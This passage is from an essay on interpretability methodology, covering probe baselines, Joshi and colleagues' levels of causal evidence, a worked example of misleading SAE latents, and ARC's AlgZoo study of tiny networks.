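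Counting words in the conversation predicts user attributes about as well as the probe, which is 94% accurate. By contrast, the truth probe detects something that the wording alone can't explain. A probe for the coordinates of places around the world also does better than a prediction from the spelling of their names, though spelling alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.61.

A floor depends on which information counts as simple, and a cleverer reading of the same text could raise it. Garg also set the ceiling to 1 for the language models because he couldn't calculate it. A probe that scores well above the floor shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

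### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss that last gap, among others, in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sort claims into three levels, and evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a probe that predicts refusals from activations supports a claim about correlation. An experiment that changes the activations and produces more refusals supports a claim about the effect of that intervention on the prompts tested. A claim about one particular prompt, such as that a certain change would have stopped a successful jailbreak, is counterfactual and requires further assumptions.

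In a review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. A typical example is calling the result of a patching experiment "the circuit" when other circuits might do the same job. The figure depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

The right level of evidence isn't enough if several explanations fit it equally well. Suppose a model represents sentiment as $s$ and topic as $t$, and an SAE learns two latents, $u = s + t$ and $v = s - t$. The latents reconstruct the activations perfectly, and a classifier can recover sentiment exactly as $(u+v)/2$. For a text with $s = 2$ and $t = 0$, both latents are 2. Setting $u$ to zero to remove sentiment leaves $s = 1$ and $t = -1$, so half of the sentiment remains and the topic has changed. A testbed that scored only reconstruction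 or classification would pass this SAE, even though it is bad for editing.

A pass can therefore be sufficient for one use and not for another. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification can tolerate any such mixing, that steering needs the right group of directions, and that editing a piece of knowledge needs each element separately. They raise the same objection to the pragmatic position, arguing that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite the SAE probes that did badly on shifted data as an example. They propose stating in advance which assumptions a result depends on and then checking them, though they concede that counterfactual guarantees are exceptionally hard to obtain in practice.

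### Should tiny networks come first?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend synthetic benchmarks as a fast way to try out designs and diagnose faults. They want researchers to check promising designs on language models afterwards. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind is more wary of toy models. ARC argues most strongly for small networks, although it aims to explain large ones.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC judges an explanation of a network by using it to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights. The explanation is good if this estimate is at least as precise as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. For a network with ten parameters, a few calculations predicted an error rate of about one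 in 13,000, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to establish that rate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

The next model its researchers studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They have not managed to explain it. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number when one position is left out. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have too many strong connections to analyse in this way, so the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the model's accuracy well.

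ARC argues that language models can easily do these tasks, so fully understanding such networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models. This is another claim of necessity with the same hidden premise. ARC also built a network for the task by hand, which reaches 99% accuracy with a fairly simple method but has 22 neurons. The trained network has only 16, so it may be hard to understand partly because it is small. A language model with more neurons available might do the same task in a simpler way, although it would also use the same components for thousands of other things.

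In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes two bets. He considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network at less than 50–50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the second bet fails, there may never be a method that meets ARC's standard on a large model, and failing AlgZoo would then be weak evidence about whether a less ambitious method is good enough to detect a hidden behaviour.
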